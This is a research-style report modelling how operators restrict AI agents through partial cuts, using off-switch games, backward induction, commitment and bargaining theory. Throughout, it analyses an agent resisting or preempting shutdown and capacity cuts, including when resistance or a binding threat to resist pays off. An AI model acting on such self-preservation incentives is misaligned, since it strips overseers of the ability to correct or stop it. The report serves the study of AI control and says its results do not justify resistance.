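# Restricting an AI agent step by step: operators, agents and credible commitment as a sequential game

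## Background: the off-switch game, partial cuts and promises

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by taking many actions on its own. Whoever runs one can restrict it without switching it off, by removing a tool, lowering its computing budget, closing its network access or shortening the time it may run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case of graded restriction involving an internal model built to work unattended for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it. Staff then wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. After replaying some of the earlier problem cases with the new safeguards, OpenAI restored limited access.

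That was a full stop followed by a partial return. An operator could also restrict an agent through a series of small reductions, and a capable agent may foresee the later ones while it responds to the present one. This is a game in the technical sense because each side's best choice depends on what the other side will do.

The *operator* is the person or institution with authority to restrict the *agent*. *Capacity* is what the agent is currently allowed and able to use, such as compute, tools, access and running time. A *cut* is one reduction of that capacity, and a full shutdown is the largest cut. A *restriction schedule* is a plan, announced or not, for which cuts to make, when to make them and where to stop. To *resist* is to oppose a cut as the operator makes it, and to *preempt* is to resist an expected cut before it comes. The *resistance odds* are the probability that resistance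 succeeds given the agent's remaining capacity, so a cut can lower the odds of successfully resisting the next one. This report models resistance only as a cost and a probability of success.

Partial cuts already appear in engineering proposals. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes a "Narrow" operation, which interrupts an agent, then lets it continue with a strict subset of its earlier permissions, for instance when it has picked a tool with more default access than the current step requires. A full stop can also take different forms, and *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of the legal rules on halting AI agents, distinguishes six sites at which someone could interrupt a system. They include the servers it runs on, the hardware beneath them and the power supply, and no legal instrument in force covers any of those three.

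### The off-switch game

The usual starting point for modelling such conflicts is *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which describes a small game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action and moves first. It can take the action at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait, in which case the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. The action is worth U to the human, and being off is worth 0. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility, but only the human knows U.

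A rational human lets the action go ahead when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, an expected value of E[max(U, 0)]. A robot that does not wait must choose between acting and switching off on its present beliefs, and the better of those is worth max(E[U], 0). Waiting is at least as good whenever

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

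and with a rational human this always holds. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, so its average cannot fall below the average of U or below 0. The inequality is strict if the robot thinks that U could be positive and could be negative.

Suppose U is +2 with probability 0.6 and −3 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, the same as switching off. Waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, because the human switches the robot off when U is −3. The gain comes from the information about U in the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare that decision with a switch that lightning might trip. A random interruption carries no information about U, so the robot gains nothing by leaving itself exposed to it.

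Human mistakes weaken the case for waiting. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, treat an unreliable human as one who picks the better option only with some probability. The value of waiting is then the gain from good actions the human correctly allows, minus the loss from bad actions the human wrongly allows. If the human errs with the same probability e in both cases, waiting in the example is worth 1.2 × (1 − e) − 1.2 × e, which stays above zero until e reaches one half. A more confident robot tolerates less error. The table keeps the payoffs at +2 and −3 and varies only the robot's belief that the action is good. Its figures are calculated here from that formula.

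| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, human never errs | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 1.20 | 50% |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 27% |
| 0.95 | 1.75 | 1.90 | 7% |

The margin falls to zero as the robot becomes certain of U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that such a robot has reason to wait only if the human never errs.

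All of this depends on the robot wanting what the human wants. An agent with an objective of its own learns nothing about what it should do from the operator's decision to cut, and the cut is simply a loss to it. Unless the text says otherwise, the agent in the following sections chooses whatever best serves its own objective, so the reason just given cannot be relied on to make it wait. The 2016 game also covers only a single decision, and the paper's conclusion names the sequential setting as future work. Later variants add private information on both sides. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the agent may not always defer, even to a rational human.

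### Replacing the switch by a dial

The off-switch game has two outcomes for the agent, on and off. Suppose instead that the operator chooses the share k of the agent's capacity to leave in place, anywhere from 0 to 1. In the simplest case, a short calculation shows that a slightly worried operator would not make a small cut.

Let the agent at full capacity be worth +2 to the operator with probability p and −3 otherwise, and let both figures shrink in proportion as the dial goes down. The expected value of leaving a share k is

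k × (2p − 3(1 − p)) = k × (5p − 3).

This expected value is linear in k. It rises with k when p is above 0.6, so the operator does best at k = 1, and falls when p is below 0.6, so the best choice is k = 0. An operator who moves from p = 0.61 to p = 0.59 goes from leaving everything in place to shutting the agent down. Intermediate settings are never strictly best, and the same holds for any operator whose expected value is linear in the retained capacity. A partial cut therefore needs some further reason, and there are at least three candidates.

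An operator may prefer a partial cut because added capacity brings diminishing benefits. The first few tools and the first hours of running time may provide most of the benefit, while expected harm keeps growing with every addition. Suppose an agent that keeps a fraction k of its capacity brings a benefit of 4√k and an expected harm of 3k. Full capacity is then worth 4 − 3 = 1, while the best setting, k = 4/9, is worth 8/3 − 4/3, or about 1.33. The operator cuts a little over half of the agent's capacity and, as long as nothing else changes, has no reason to cut further.

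An operator may also cut capacity only partway in order to learn about the agent. Take p = 0.5, so that running the agent at full capacity loses 0.5 on average and an operator with a single decision would shut it down. Now add a second round, and suppose that running the agent at one fifth of its capacity is enough to show whether it is good or bad. A trial at that level loses 0.1 on average. In the second round, the operator restores full capacity if the agent is good and shuts it down if it is bad, for an average gain of 0.5 × 2 = 1. The total is 0.9, compared with 0.5 if the first round runs at full capacity and 0 if the operator shuts the agent down immediately. OpenAI's restored access resembles this, since the company presents limited, monitored use as a way to find failures that its tests miss. The result depends on a small amount of capacity revealing a lot. If the chance of finding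 out rose only in proportion to the capacity left running, the total would again be a straight line in k, and the operator would run the trial at full capacity or not at all.

The remaining reason for a partial cut is to avoid resistance. Suppose the agent values its whole capacity at 10, loses 1 by resisting, and has a 0.2 probability of resisting successfully. If it considers only the present cut, it resists when 0.2 times its loss from the cut exceeds 1, so the loss must be more than 5. It would resist a shutdown, which takes all 10, but not a cut of 3. An operator who wants to shut the agent down completely therefore has a motive to start with a cut of 3.

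What the operator does next depends on which of these reasons it has, and an agent able to model its operator could take that into account. An operator that gains less from each further cut will reach a point where it stops. One that is learning may change course in either direction. One that makes small cuts to avoid a fight has no reason to stop before reaching its target. The first cut may look the same in all three cases, and an agent that suspects the third has more at stake than the 3 units it is about to lose.

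### Equilibrium, discounting and commitment

An agent that looks ahead may act before the later cuts arrive. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the general point in a passage quoted in Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*: "we can expect AI systems to act preemptively to preserve their own existence". Russell says this holds "given more or less any definite objective", and Conitzer stresses the "more or less". Whether acting early benefits the agent depends on the sequence of choices that follows, which game theory has standard tools for analysing.

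The main concept is the *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which each player's choice is best at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. It rules out empty threats. Suppose an operator warns that it will answer any resistance to a small cut with a full shutdown. If a shutdown after the resistance ends would only deprive the operator of useful work, the operator will not carry it out, and an agent that foresees this will ignore the warning. The same applies to promises. An operator may announce that it will make only one cut, but if a second cut would benefit the operator later, the agent has no reason to believe the announcement.

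When the last round is known, *backward induction* finds such equilibria by solving that round first, then the one before it given that answer, and so on back to the beginning. It is also used as an assumption about how an agent makes decisions. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes it as the agent predicting what would follow at the next step from each of its current options, and using those predictions to value the options. Thorstad adds that some authors reject it as a principle of choice over time, so predictions that rest on it hold only for agents that reason this way.

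Payoffs in later rounds usually count for less than payoffs now. The *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, is the present value of a payoff of 1 received one round later. With a discount factor of 0.9, a benefit of 1 in every round for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and with a factor of 0.99 it is worth 100. A risk of shutdown works like additional discounting. The *hazard rate* is the probability that a cut or shutdown arrives in a given round if it has not arrived before. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers a patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.99, that faces a permanent 1 per cent chance of shutdown at each step. Its expected stream of rewards is worth about 50 rounds' reward, half of the 100 it would be worth without the risk.

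A *commitment* is a choice made in advance that a player cannot later undo, even when undoing it would benefit that player. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes "soft" commitment devices, which attach a consequence such as a penalty to breaking one's word, from "hard" ones, which remove the option. Without either, the players can face a *commitment problem*, in which both would gain from a promise that one of them would later prefer to break, so the other does not believe it. For example, an operator might be content to reduce an agent's capacity from 10 to 7, and the agent might accept 7 if it could count on keeping it. But at 7 the agent may be less able to oppose a further cut, and the operator may find that cut attractive. An agent that expects this may fight the first cut, even though a believable promise to stop at 7 would have left both sides better off. *War as a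 Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) examines the same pattern in conflicts between states whose relative power is changing.

### Two literatures and the gap between them

We found no model in the research literature in which an operator makes successive partial cuts and the agent foresees them. Our multi-round game combines work on off switches with work on bargaining under shifting power. We name the source of each published result, and we worked out the other derivations and numerical examples ourselves.

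The closest bargaining model is in Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026). Humans and an AI divide resources over two periods, and the AI's bargaining position improves between them. After the first period, the humans can halt the transition to a more capable AI and keep the existing division, and they do so when the later agreement would give them less. Halting can leave both sides worse off than some division available in the second period. Mohseni shows that this inefficiency disappears if the AI can commit in advance to a second-period share. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, likewise traces commitment problems to rapid increases in AI capabilities.

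A series of cuts reverses these roles. The agent's position declines from round to round, and the operator's promise is the one in doubt. The declining side should still have a reason to act while it can, but the published results do not automatically apply. In Mohseni's model, humans can halt the process at will, whereas an agent that resists a cut may fail and gives something up by trying. The shift in power in that model also comes from outside, through growing AI capability. Under a restriction schedule, the operator causes the shift and can choose the size of each cut.

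Some off-switch models run over many steps, but they don't let the operator restrict the agent by degrees. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) have the agent choose at each step between acting alone and asking, while the human simultaneously chooses between trusting and overseeing. If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human can replace that one action or shut the agent down. If the agent acts alone, the human cannot override it. Overman and Bayati deliberately leave out forced intervention to isolate what makes an agent defer voluntarily, so the model has no operator who imposes a cut. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also extends the off-switch game to many steps, and aims to specify reward functions under which an agent accepts correction.

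Saklakov comes closer to modelling an agent that fights back. At any step the agent can accept a one-time penalty to take control permanently, and until then it risks being shut down. The attempt always succeeds, however, so a cut can't lower the agent's chance of success. The shutdown risk is fixed, and the human chooses strategically only in a separate game, where the options are to trust the agent or shut it down first.

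### What the model assumes about the agent

The game assumes an agent that values its capacity. Here, as in Mohseni, preferences summarise what a system reliably does, with no commitment about its inner states. An agent values its capacity at 10 if it makes the choices a player with that payoff would make.

Whether actual systems meet the assumption is open to dispute. The standard argument that they will is that continued operation helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to protect it. Thorstad replies that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for what humans want. Staying on may serve one of these goals without serving all of them taken together, so the argument needs premises about which goals an agent has and how it weighs them. Partial cuts add to the objection, because how much a cut matters to an agent depends on what it needs the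 lost capacity for. Shutdown interferes with nearly any task, but an agent whose task needs no network access loses little when the operator closes the network.

The opposite disposition, to accept correction, restriction and shutdown by one's legitimate operators, is called *corrigibility*. Thorstad recalls the original and more demanding list from 2015 by Nate Soares and colleagues, on which a corrigible agent also does not deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. An agent fully corrigible in this sense would accept every cut in the game, whatever the numbers were.

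The game does not address whether an agent ought to resist. It can show that an agent has an incentive to resist under certain conditions, and such a result mainly helps an operator identify conditions to avoid. It does not justify the agent's resistance. In the dial example, the agent worth −3 to its operator may have just as strong an incentive to resist as the agent worth +2.

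## Solving a game of several cuts from the last round back

In the dial example, an agent that considered only the present cut accepted a loss of 3 but would have fought a shutdown. A three-round game shows what changes when the agent looks ahead. This game was made up for this report, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short, and doesn't describe an actual system.

### The rules

The agent starts with 3 units of capacity. Each unit is worth 1 per round to whoever controls it. In each round the operator either cuts one unit or holds, and a cut takes effect immediately. The agent then accepts or resists the cut.

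Resistance reduces the agent's payoff by 1. It succeeds with probability 0.6 if the agent held 3 units when the cut came, 0.3 if it held 2, and 0.1 if it held 1. Success gives the agent all 3 units in the present round and every later one, while the operator loses 10 and controls nothing from then on. Failure leaves the agent with nothing for the rest of the game and gives the operator all 3 units. In both cases, neither side makes any further decisions. Both sides know the rules, including the number of rounds, and neither discounts the future.

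Suppose the operator cuts in round 1. Successful resistance would give the agent 3 units in each of the three rounds, or 9 in total, so resisting is worth 0.6 × 9 − 1 = 4.4. If the agent expects no further cuts, accepting is worth 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, so it accepts. If it expects another cut in each later round, accepting is worth 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, so it resists. The first cut takes one unit in both cases, and only the agent's expectation about later rounds differs.

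### Working back from round 3

The agent should expect those later cuts only if the operator will want to make them when the time comes. We can work this out by backward induction, starting in round 3, where neither side has later rounds to consider. The table lists every position the players can reach before anyone resists. Each payoff covers the game from the round of that position to the end, assuming that both sides choose their best option afterwards.

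| Round | Units the agent holds | Agent: accept a cut | Agent: resist a cut | Operator: cut | Operator: hold | Operator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −0.7 | 3 | 2 | cut |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | −0.1 | 2 | 1 | cut |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | cut |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 3 | cut |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.6 | 3 | 1 | cut |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4.4 | −2.4 | 3 | hold |

In round 3, the agent accepts a cut however many units it holds. Even with all 3 units, resisting brings only 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8, while accepting leaves it with 2. The operator therefore always cuts in the last round.

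If the agent accepted the first cut, it holds 2 units in round 2. Accepting again leaves it 1 unit now, which it loses in round 3, for a total of 1. Resisting is worth 0.3 × 6 − 1 = 0.8, so it accepts. The operator gets 2 + 3 = 5 by cutting and 1 + 2 = 3 by holding, so it cuts. If the agent still holds 3 units in round 2, accepting is worth 2 + 1 = 3 and resisting is worth 0.6 × 6 − 1 = 2.6. The agent accepts here too, and the operator again cuts.

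An agent that accepts a cut in round 1 knows that two more will follow, leaving it a total of 3. Resisting is worth 4.4, so it resists. The operator's expected payoff from provoking that resistance is 0.4 × 9 − 0.6 × 10 = −2.4. If the operator holds instead, it loses nothing in round 1 and enters round 2 in a position worth 3. So the operator waits, then cuts in rounds 2 and 3. It gains 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, and the agent keeps 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

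The agent never resists in this equilibrium, but the possibility that it could affects when the operator cuts. If the agent considered only the present cut and assumed its capacity would stay the same afterwards, the operator could cut in all three rounds and gain 6. The rules let the agent resist only when the operator makes a cut. Letting it preempt in the first round, when the operator makes no cut, would change nothing, because the agent gets 6 by waiting and 4.4 by preempting.

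### A schedule the operator could bind itself to

Waiting makes the operator worse off, because the agent keeps all 3 units for a round. The operator could do better if it were able to bind itself in advance. The next table gives the result of each of the eight possible schedules if the operator cannot depart from it.

| Binding schedule | Agent's total if it accepts every cut | Agent's response | Operator's gain |
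|---|---|---|---|
| hold, hold, hold | 9 | nothing to resist | 0 |
| hold, hold, cut | 8 | accepts | 1 |
| hold, cut, hold | 7 | accepts | 2 |
| hold, cut, cut | 6 | accepts | 3 |
| cut, hold, hold | 6 | accepts | 3 |
| cut, hold, cut | 5 | accepts | 4 |
| cut, cut, hold | 4 | resists in round 1 | −2.4 |
| cut, cut, cut | 3 | resists in round 1 | −2.4 |

The operator's best schedule is to cut, hold, and cut again. The agent accepts the first cut because this schedule gives it 5 unit-rounds, more than the 4.4 it expects from resisting. No schedule that starts with a cut and avoids resistance can give the operator more. The two sides share 9 unit-rounds when nobody resists. The agent must receive at least 4.4 of them, and units can't be divided, so it gets at least 5 and the operator gets at most 4.

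If the operator binds itself to make one cut and then stop (the schedule "cut, hold, hold"), it gets 3 and the agent gets 6. These are also their payoffs without a promise. The operator gains nothing because it promises more restraint than the agent needs in order to accept.

Without the binding, the operator merely announces "cut, hold, cut". If the agent accepts the first cut, it has 2 units in round 2. The operator can then hold as announced and gain a further 3, or cut and gain a further 5. It prefers to cut, and the agent, whose odds have fallen to 0.3, would accept. The agent can work this out in round 1. The announced schedule is therefore worth 3 to the agent instead of 5, so it resists the first cut, and an operator that foresees this does not make that cut.

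The promise fails because the agent's odds fall. In round 2, with 2 units, the agent would resist another cut if its odds were above one third, because 6 times the odds, minus 1, would then exceed 1. Suppose the odds at 2 units were 0.35, with everything else unchanged. Cutting in round 2 would bring the operator 0.65 × 6 − 0.35 × 10 = 0.4, against 3 for holding. The operator would therefore hold without any promise, the agent would know this, and "cut, hold, cut" would be the equilibrium. The operator would gain 4 instead of 3. The agent would be harder to restrict but would end with 5 instead of 6, because the operator could safely begin a round earlier.

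The example so far is not a full commitment problem, because commitment moves one unit-round from the agent to the operator and does not make both better off. The operator can avoid the worst outcome by waiting, and it loses little by doing so only because the rules attach no penalty to delay. But operators often restrict an agent because some of its capacity is doing damage. If the third unit causes the operator an extra loss of h when the agent still has it in round 1, waiting is worth 3 − h. Once h exceeds 5.4, the operator prefers to cut at once and face resistance, for an expected payoff of −2.4. Under the binding schedule the operator would get 4 instead of −2.4, and the agent would get 5 instead of an expected 4.4, so commitment would now make both better off.

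### Commitment as the removal of branches

A game of this kind can be drawn as a tree. Each point where a player decides is a node, each option is a branch, and each way the game can end is a leaf with a payoff for every player. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) uses this tree to define commitment exactly. The paper is about smart contracts, which are programs that a player deploys on a blockchain to act on its behalf and cannot change afterwards. However complicated the program is, the other players need to know only which moves it rules out, so committing amounts to deleting branches at one's own nodes. A player must leave at least one option at each node and must delete the same options at nodes it cannot tell apart. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach call such a deletion a "cut", but "pruning" avoids confusion with a cut in capacity.

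The opportunity to commit then becomes an ordinary move. A new node goes at the top of the tree, with one branch for each pruning the player could choose. Each branch leads to the game that remains after that pruning. Backward induction solves the enlarged tree. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove that giving one player such a move is equivalent to a Stackelberg equilibrium. The term comes from the name of an economist who in 1934 described a leading firm that fixes its strategy first and a second firm that responds.

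In the three-round game the operator needs to remove only one option, which is cutting in round 2 after the agent has accepted a cut in round 1. The operator must then hold in round 2, which raises the agent's total from accepting the first cut from 3 to 5, so the agent accepts. The operator still prefers to cut in round 3, as the schedule provides, and it now also prefers to cut in round 1, because that gives it 4 instead of the 3 it gets by waiting. The operator would have liked the removed option best on reaching round 2, but removing it helps because the agent decides whether to fight before then.

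Pruning can also make threats believable. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, give an example in which one player may hand over a coin or keep it, and a second player may then destroy both players. Without commitment, the first player keeps the coin, because the second would not choose destruction afterwards. If the second player has bound itself to destroy both players unless it gets the coin, the first hands it over. Landis and Schwartzbach compare this to the sealed letters in which a new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike has destroyed the government. Retaliation would serve no purpose by then, but the possibility that the letters order it may deter the strike.

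If the agent in the capacity game could bind itself to resist every cut, the operator's expected payoff from its first cut would be −2.4 in round 1, −3.6 in round 2 and −4.8 in round 3. The operator would therefore never cut, and the agent would keep all 9 unit-rounds. Without that binding, the agent's threat to resist is not credible. In round 3, an agent with 3 units gets 2 by accepting a cut and 0.8 by resisting, so both sides know it will accept.

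If both sides can bind themselves, the order matters, and Landis and Schwartzbach note that committing first is generally an advantage. But an operator that commits first would have to delete the one tempting branch and also give up the option of holding in rounds 1 and 3, so that the scheduled cuts go ahead whatever the agent later commits to. The agent's best reply to that fixed schedule is to accept it and get 5.

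Landis and Schwartzbach point out that a game ends the same way whoever can commit, whenever all players have the same favourite outcome and the game already leads to it. An off-switch game between a rational human and a robot that wants exactly what the human wants is close to that case, because neither has anything to gain by committing. In the three-round game, by contrast, the operator gains 3 if nobody can commit, 4 if only the operator can, and 0 if only the agent can.

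### What a known last round does

If the agent resists successfully, it gains 3 units for every round that remains, so the possible gain falls from 9 in round 1 to 6 in round 2 and 3 in round 3. The operator can therefore wait, because the agent will accept a cut in round 2 that it would have resisted in round 1, even if it still has its full capacity and a 0.6 chance of success.

A longer game need not help the operator. By the same method, with four to seven rounds and everything else unchanged, the operator waits until two rounds remain, then cuts twice and gains 3. With eight rounds, defeating the agent at the outset would be worth 24 to the operator, so a first-round cut that the agent resists has an expected value of 0.4 × 24 − 0.6 × 10 = 3.6. This is more than the operator gains by waiting, so it cuts in the first round and provokes resistance. The operator switches because the value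 of defeating the agent grows with the length of the game while the loss from successful resistance stays at 10. If that loss were larger, the operator would go on waiting.

An agent hired for a run of fixed length, or one with a published retirement date, has something like a known last round. Many agents do not, and games without a last round have other equilibria. Even researchers can miss this difference. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) discusses an experiment in which language models played fifteen rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the players know that round 15 is the last, backward induction predicts defection in every round. The models cooperated in about nine rounds out of ten and continued to cooperate through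 the end of the game. The first version of the paper compared this with the backward-induction prediction. A correction withdrew the comparison because the prompt had told the models the current round number but not when the game would end.

### The chain-store paradox

Even with a known last round, the method can lead to a strategy that few people would follow. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) describes the best-known case. A chain store has branches in twenty towns, and in each town, in turn, one potential competitor decides whether to enter the market. If the competitor stays out, it earns 1 and the chain earns 5. If it enters, the chain can either share the market, so that each earns 2, or start a price war, so that each earns 0. Every competitor sees what happened in the earlier towns.

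In the twentieth town the chain has no later competitor to deter, so it shares the market, and the competitor, knowing this, enters. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore could not deter the twentieth competitor, and the chain shares there as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. All twenty competitors enter, and the chain earns 20 × 2 = 40. Yet a manager might decide to fight every entrant in the first seventeen towns and share only in the last three. If that policy kept all seventeen competitors out, the chain would earn 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Even if ten of the seventeen entered and met a price war, it would earn 7 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 41.

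Selten found no error in the induction, but he concluded that well-informed players could not be expected to follow it, and he warned against reading the story as a model of real firms. He argued that people decide at several levels, by routine, by imagining how events might unfold, and by strict reasoning, and that they do not always act on the rational solution even when they see it. Later game theorists instead changed the game so that the competitors are slightly unsure what the chain store wants.

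An operator that hopes to earn belief by keeping its word faces the same difficulty. Suppose it restricts twenty agents one after another, each in its own three-round game, and each agent can see how the operator treated the earlier ones. If every agent believed the schedule "cut, hold, cut" and the operator kept to it, the operator would gain 80 in total. With the twentieth agent, however, the operator has no reputation left to protect and would cut in round 2, so that agent does not believe the schedule. Since keeping its word to the nineteenth agent would not change this, the operator would cut in round 2 there too, and the nineteenth agent does not believe the schedule either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier agent, so the operator gains only 3 from each, or 60 in total.

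Backward induction rules out building trust by keeping promises, because the agents know exactly what the operator wants and when the series ends. This result is counterintuitive, as it is in the chain-store story. Breaking the schedule once gains the operator 2, since it gets 6 from that agent instead of 4, but it would lose 1 on each later agent if they stopped believing it. With more than two agents still to come, keeping its word looks like the better policy, and after a few kept promises the next agent might well expect another.

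### Whether players reason back this far

Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, objects to the certainty in such arguments. He asks the reader to choose between a sure sum and a gamble that pays the reader a million dollars if a stranger chooses to receive one dollar rather than nothing, and pays the reader nothing otherwise. Most of the people he asked would take a sure sum of somewhat less than a million, even when he told them the stranger was very sensible. Other people make mistakes, skip analysis that doesn't seem worth the trouble, or have their own idea of what is rational. Rosenthal still works backwards, but he has each player assign a probability to every later move, including moves that a perfect reasoner would never make.

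In backward induction, small doubts about what later players will do can add up. Rosenthal shows this in a game, later known as the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to stop or to pass, and passing raises the total at stake. Under strict backward induction, the first player stops at once. Rosenthal instead assumes that a player is more likely to pick the better option the more they gain by it. The last player gains 1 by stopping and so stops with probability 0.9. The player before therefore expects 8 from stopping and 7.3 from passing, and this smaller gap lowers the probability of stopping to 0.78. Further back, passing becomes the better option, and it becomes certain before the induction reaches the first move.

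In the three-round game, doubt makes the agent readier to resist and the operator more cautious. Suppose the operator announces "cut, hold, cut" without binding itself, and the agent believes with probability q that it will hold in round 2. Accepting the first cut is then worth 5q + 3(1 − q), which exceeds 4.4 when q is above 0.7, so the agent can accept without proof that the operator will keep its word. In equilibrium the operator cuts in round 2 because the agent will accept, but the agent prefers accepting by only 3 to 2.6. If the agent resists there, the operator's expected payoff is −3.6. The operator should therefore cut in round 2 only if it puts the chance of resistance below about 30 per cent. Otherwise it should wait for round 3, where the agent loses much more by resisting than it gains.

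The main defence of backward induction concerns what players know about each other. Aumann's *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) proves that play reaches the backward-induction outcome if the players are rational, all know this, all know that all know it, and so on without end. Balkenborg and Winter's *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction* (1997) shows that a weaker condition is enough. Each player must be rational, but need only know that those who move later are rational and know the same about whoever moves after them. In the example, the agent deciding in round 1 must know that the operator will act rationally in round 2, that the operator will then know the agent will accept, and so on to the end. Balkenborg and Winter call the condition comparatively weak but not innocuous, because the chain of knowledge has to be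 as long as the game.

Under backward induction the operator holds in round 1, so an agent that sees a cut there has seen the operator depart from the solution, and may have reason to doubt that the same reasoning predicts the operator's next move. Binmore questioned backward induction for this reason in 1987, arguing that rational players need not keep to it once someone has deviated. The operator may have cut early because it takes the agent to be short-sighted and means to go on cutting, in which case the agent should resist. It may instead intend to hold in round 2, and an agent at least 70 per cent sure of that should accept. The agent cannot tell from the payoffs alone which explanation is correct. Aumann's *On the Centipede Game* (1998) avoids part of the problem for that game. It shows that the first player stops at once if it is common knowledge at the start that everyone will choose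 rationally at the points play actually reaches, with no assumption about choices at points it does not reach.

People rarely stop at once in experiments, perhaps because they cannot reason backwards. *Checkmate* (Levitt, List and Sadoff, 2009) tested this explanation against the alternatives by having 206 tournament chess players play two games. In the centipede game, the first player could stop immediately and take 4 dollars, but only 3.9 per cent did. An earlier experiment with chess players had found 69 per cent, and using similar instructions and payoffs did not remove the difference. In the other game, players took turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reached exactly 100 won. This game requires reasoning backwards, but the best move does not depend on what a player believes about the opponent. In 57.3 per cent of pairs, someone found the winning sequence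 at the first opportunity. When the range was 1 to 10, which makes the pattern harder to see, the share fell to 12.6 per cent.

Fifteen players made no mistake in either version of the number game. Between them, they had ten chances to stop the centipede game at its first move, and they passed every time. An inability to reason backwards cannot explain their passing. Passing was also profitable against these opponents, since first movers who passed earned 44.85 dollars on average. Their play fits Rosenthal's version of the method better than the strict one, although generosity and habits of cooperation among chess players could also explain it.

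The evidence for language models is thinner and partly contradictory. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters play a game in which each player decides how much to pay into a common pot. The models contributed less when the prompt described a game of fixed length than when it described one that could continue after any round. Yet they did not contribute less in the final round, even when the prompt identified it as final. Teo interprets this as the models recalling what suits a type of game without working through the particular one. He also cites a benchmark by Affonso, covering twenty-five models, in which cooperation did collapse in the last round. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, analysed nearly 32,000 explanations that models gave for their moves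 in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The models often reasoned about how long the game would last and what the opponent would do, and there was evidence that this reasoning shaped their choices.

An agent that behaved like Teo's models might notice that the operator had a schedule without working out which cut comes next. Its response to the first cut would then depend on how the operator described the schedule, and comparing 3 with 4.4 would not predict it.

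## Why a series of small cuts may never be resisted

In the three-round game, the agent resisted the first cut because losing one whole unit halved its odds and left it exposed to two more cuts. An operator that can choose the size of each cut may find one so small that the agent would rather accept it than fight, even knowing that more will follow. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, proves a similar result for two states that divide territory, where a state with more territory is more likely to win a war. One state can take everything from the other, slice by slice, without provoking a fight. The operator corresponds to the state that takes territory, which Fearon calls state 1, and the agent corresponds to state 2. The formulas below are Fearon's unless otherwise noted, while the AI examples and their numbers are new.

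### The rules and the equilibrium

Let x be the share of the agent's capacity that the operator has withdrawn so far, so that the agent holds 1 − x. In each round the operator sets a new share, x′, and the agent accepts or resists. If it accepts, the operator gets x′ for that round, the agent gets 1 − x′, and another round follows. The game has no last round. If the agent resists, the winner controls the whole capacity from then on, which is worth 1 per round, and the loser gets nothing. Resistance also lowers each side's payoff, the agent's by c. Both sides know all this and have the same discount factor δ.

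The operator wins a fight with probability p(x), where x is the share it had withdrawn *before* the present cut. In Fearon's setting, a state that has just seized land has not yet had time to turn it into military strength. Likewise, an agent that resists at once still has its old odds. If it accepts the cut, the operator's probability of winning a fight over the next one is p(x′).

Resisting now is worth (1 − p(x))/(1 − δ) − c to the agent. If it accepts, it gets 1 − x′ in this round and can still resist in the next one. The largest cut it will accept makes the two options equal:

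(1 − p(x))/(1 − δ) − c = (1 − x′) + δ × [(1 − p(x′))/(1 − δ) − c].

Fearon proves that the game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the operator makes exactly this cut in every round and the agent accepts. The agent accepts any smaller cut because it can always resist one round later, so the right-hand side is the least it can expect after accepting. It refuses any larger cut because it cannot expect better treatment later to make up for the bigger loss. An operator that can always get the equilibrium cut accepted will never leave the agent better off than a fight would. The operator prefers the cut to a fight because a fight destroys value for both sides. The agent ends up with the same value either way, so the operator keeps everything that avoiding the fight saves.

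The proof needs the operator to be able to make cuts as small as it likes, and it needs p to be continuous, so that a small cut changes the odds only a little. Both conditions matter later.

### Equal slices

The simplest case is p(x) = x, where the operator's chance of winning equals the share it has already withdrawn. The equation then reduces to

x′ = x + c(1 − δ)².

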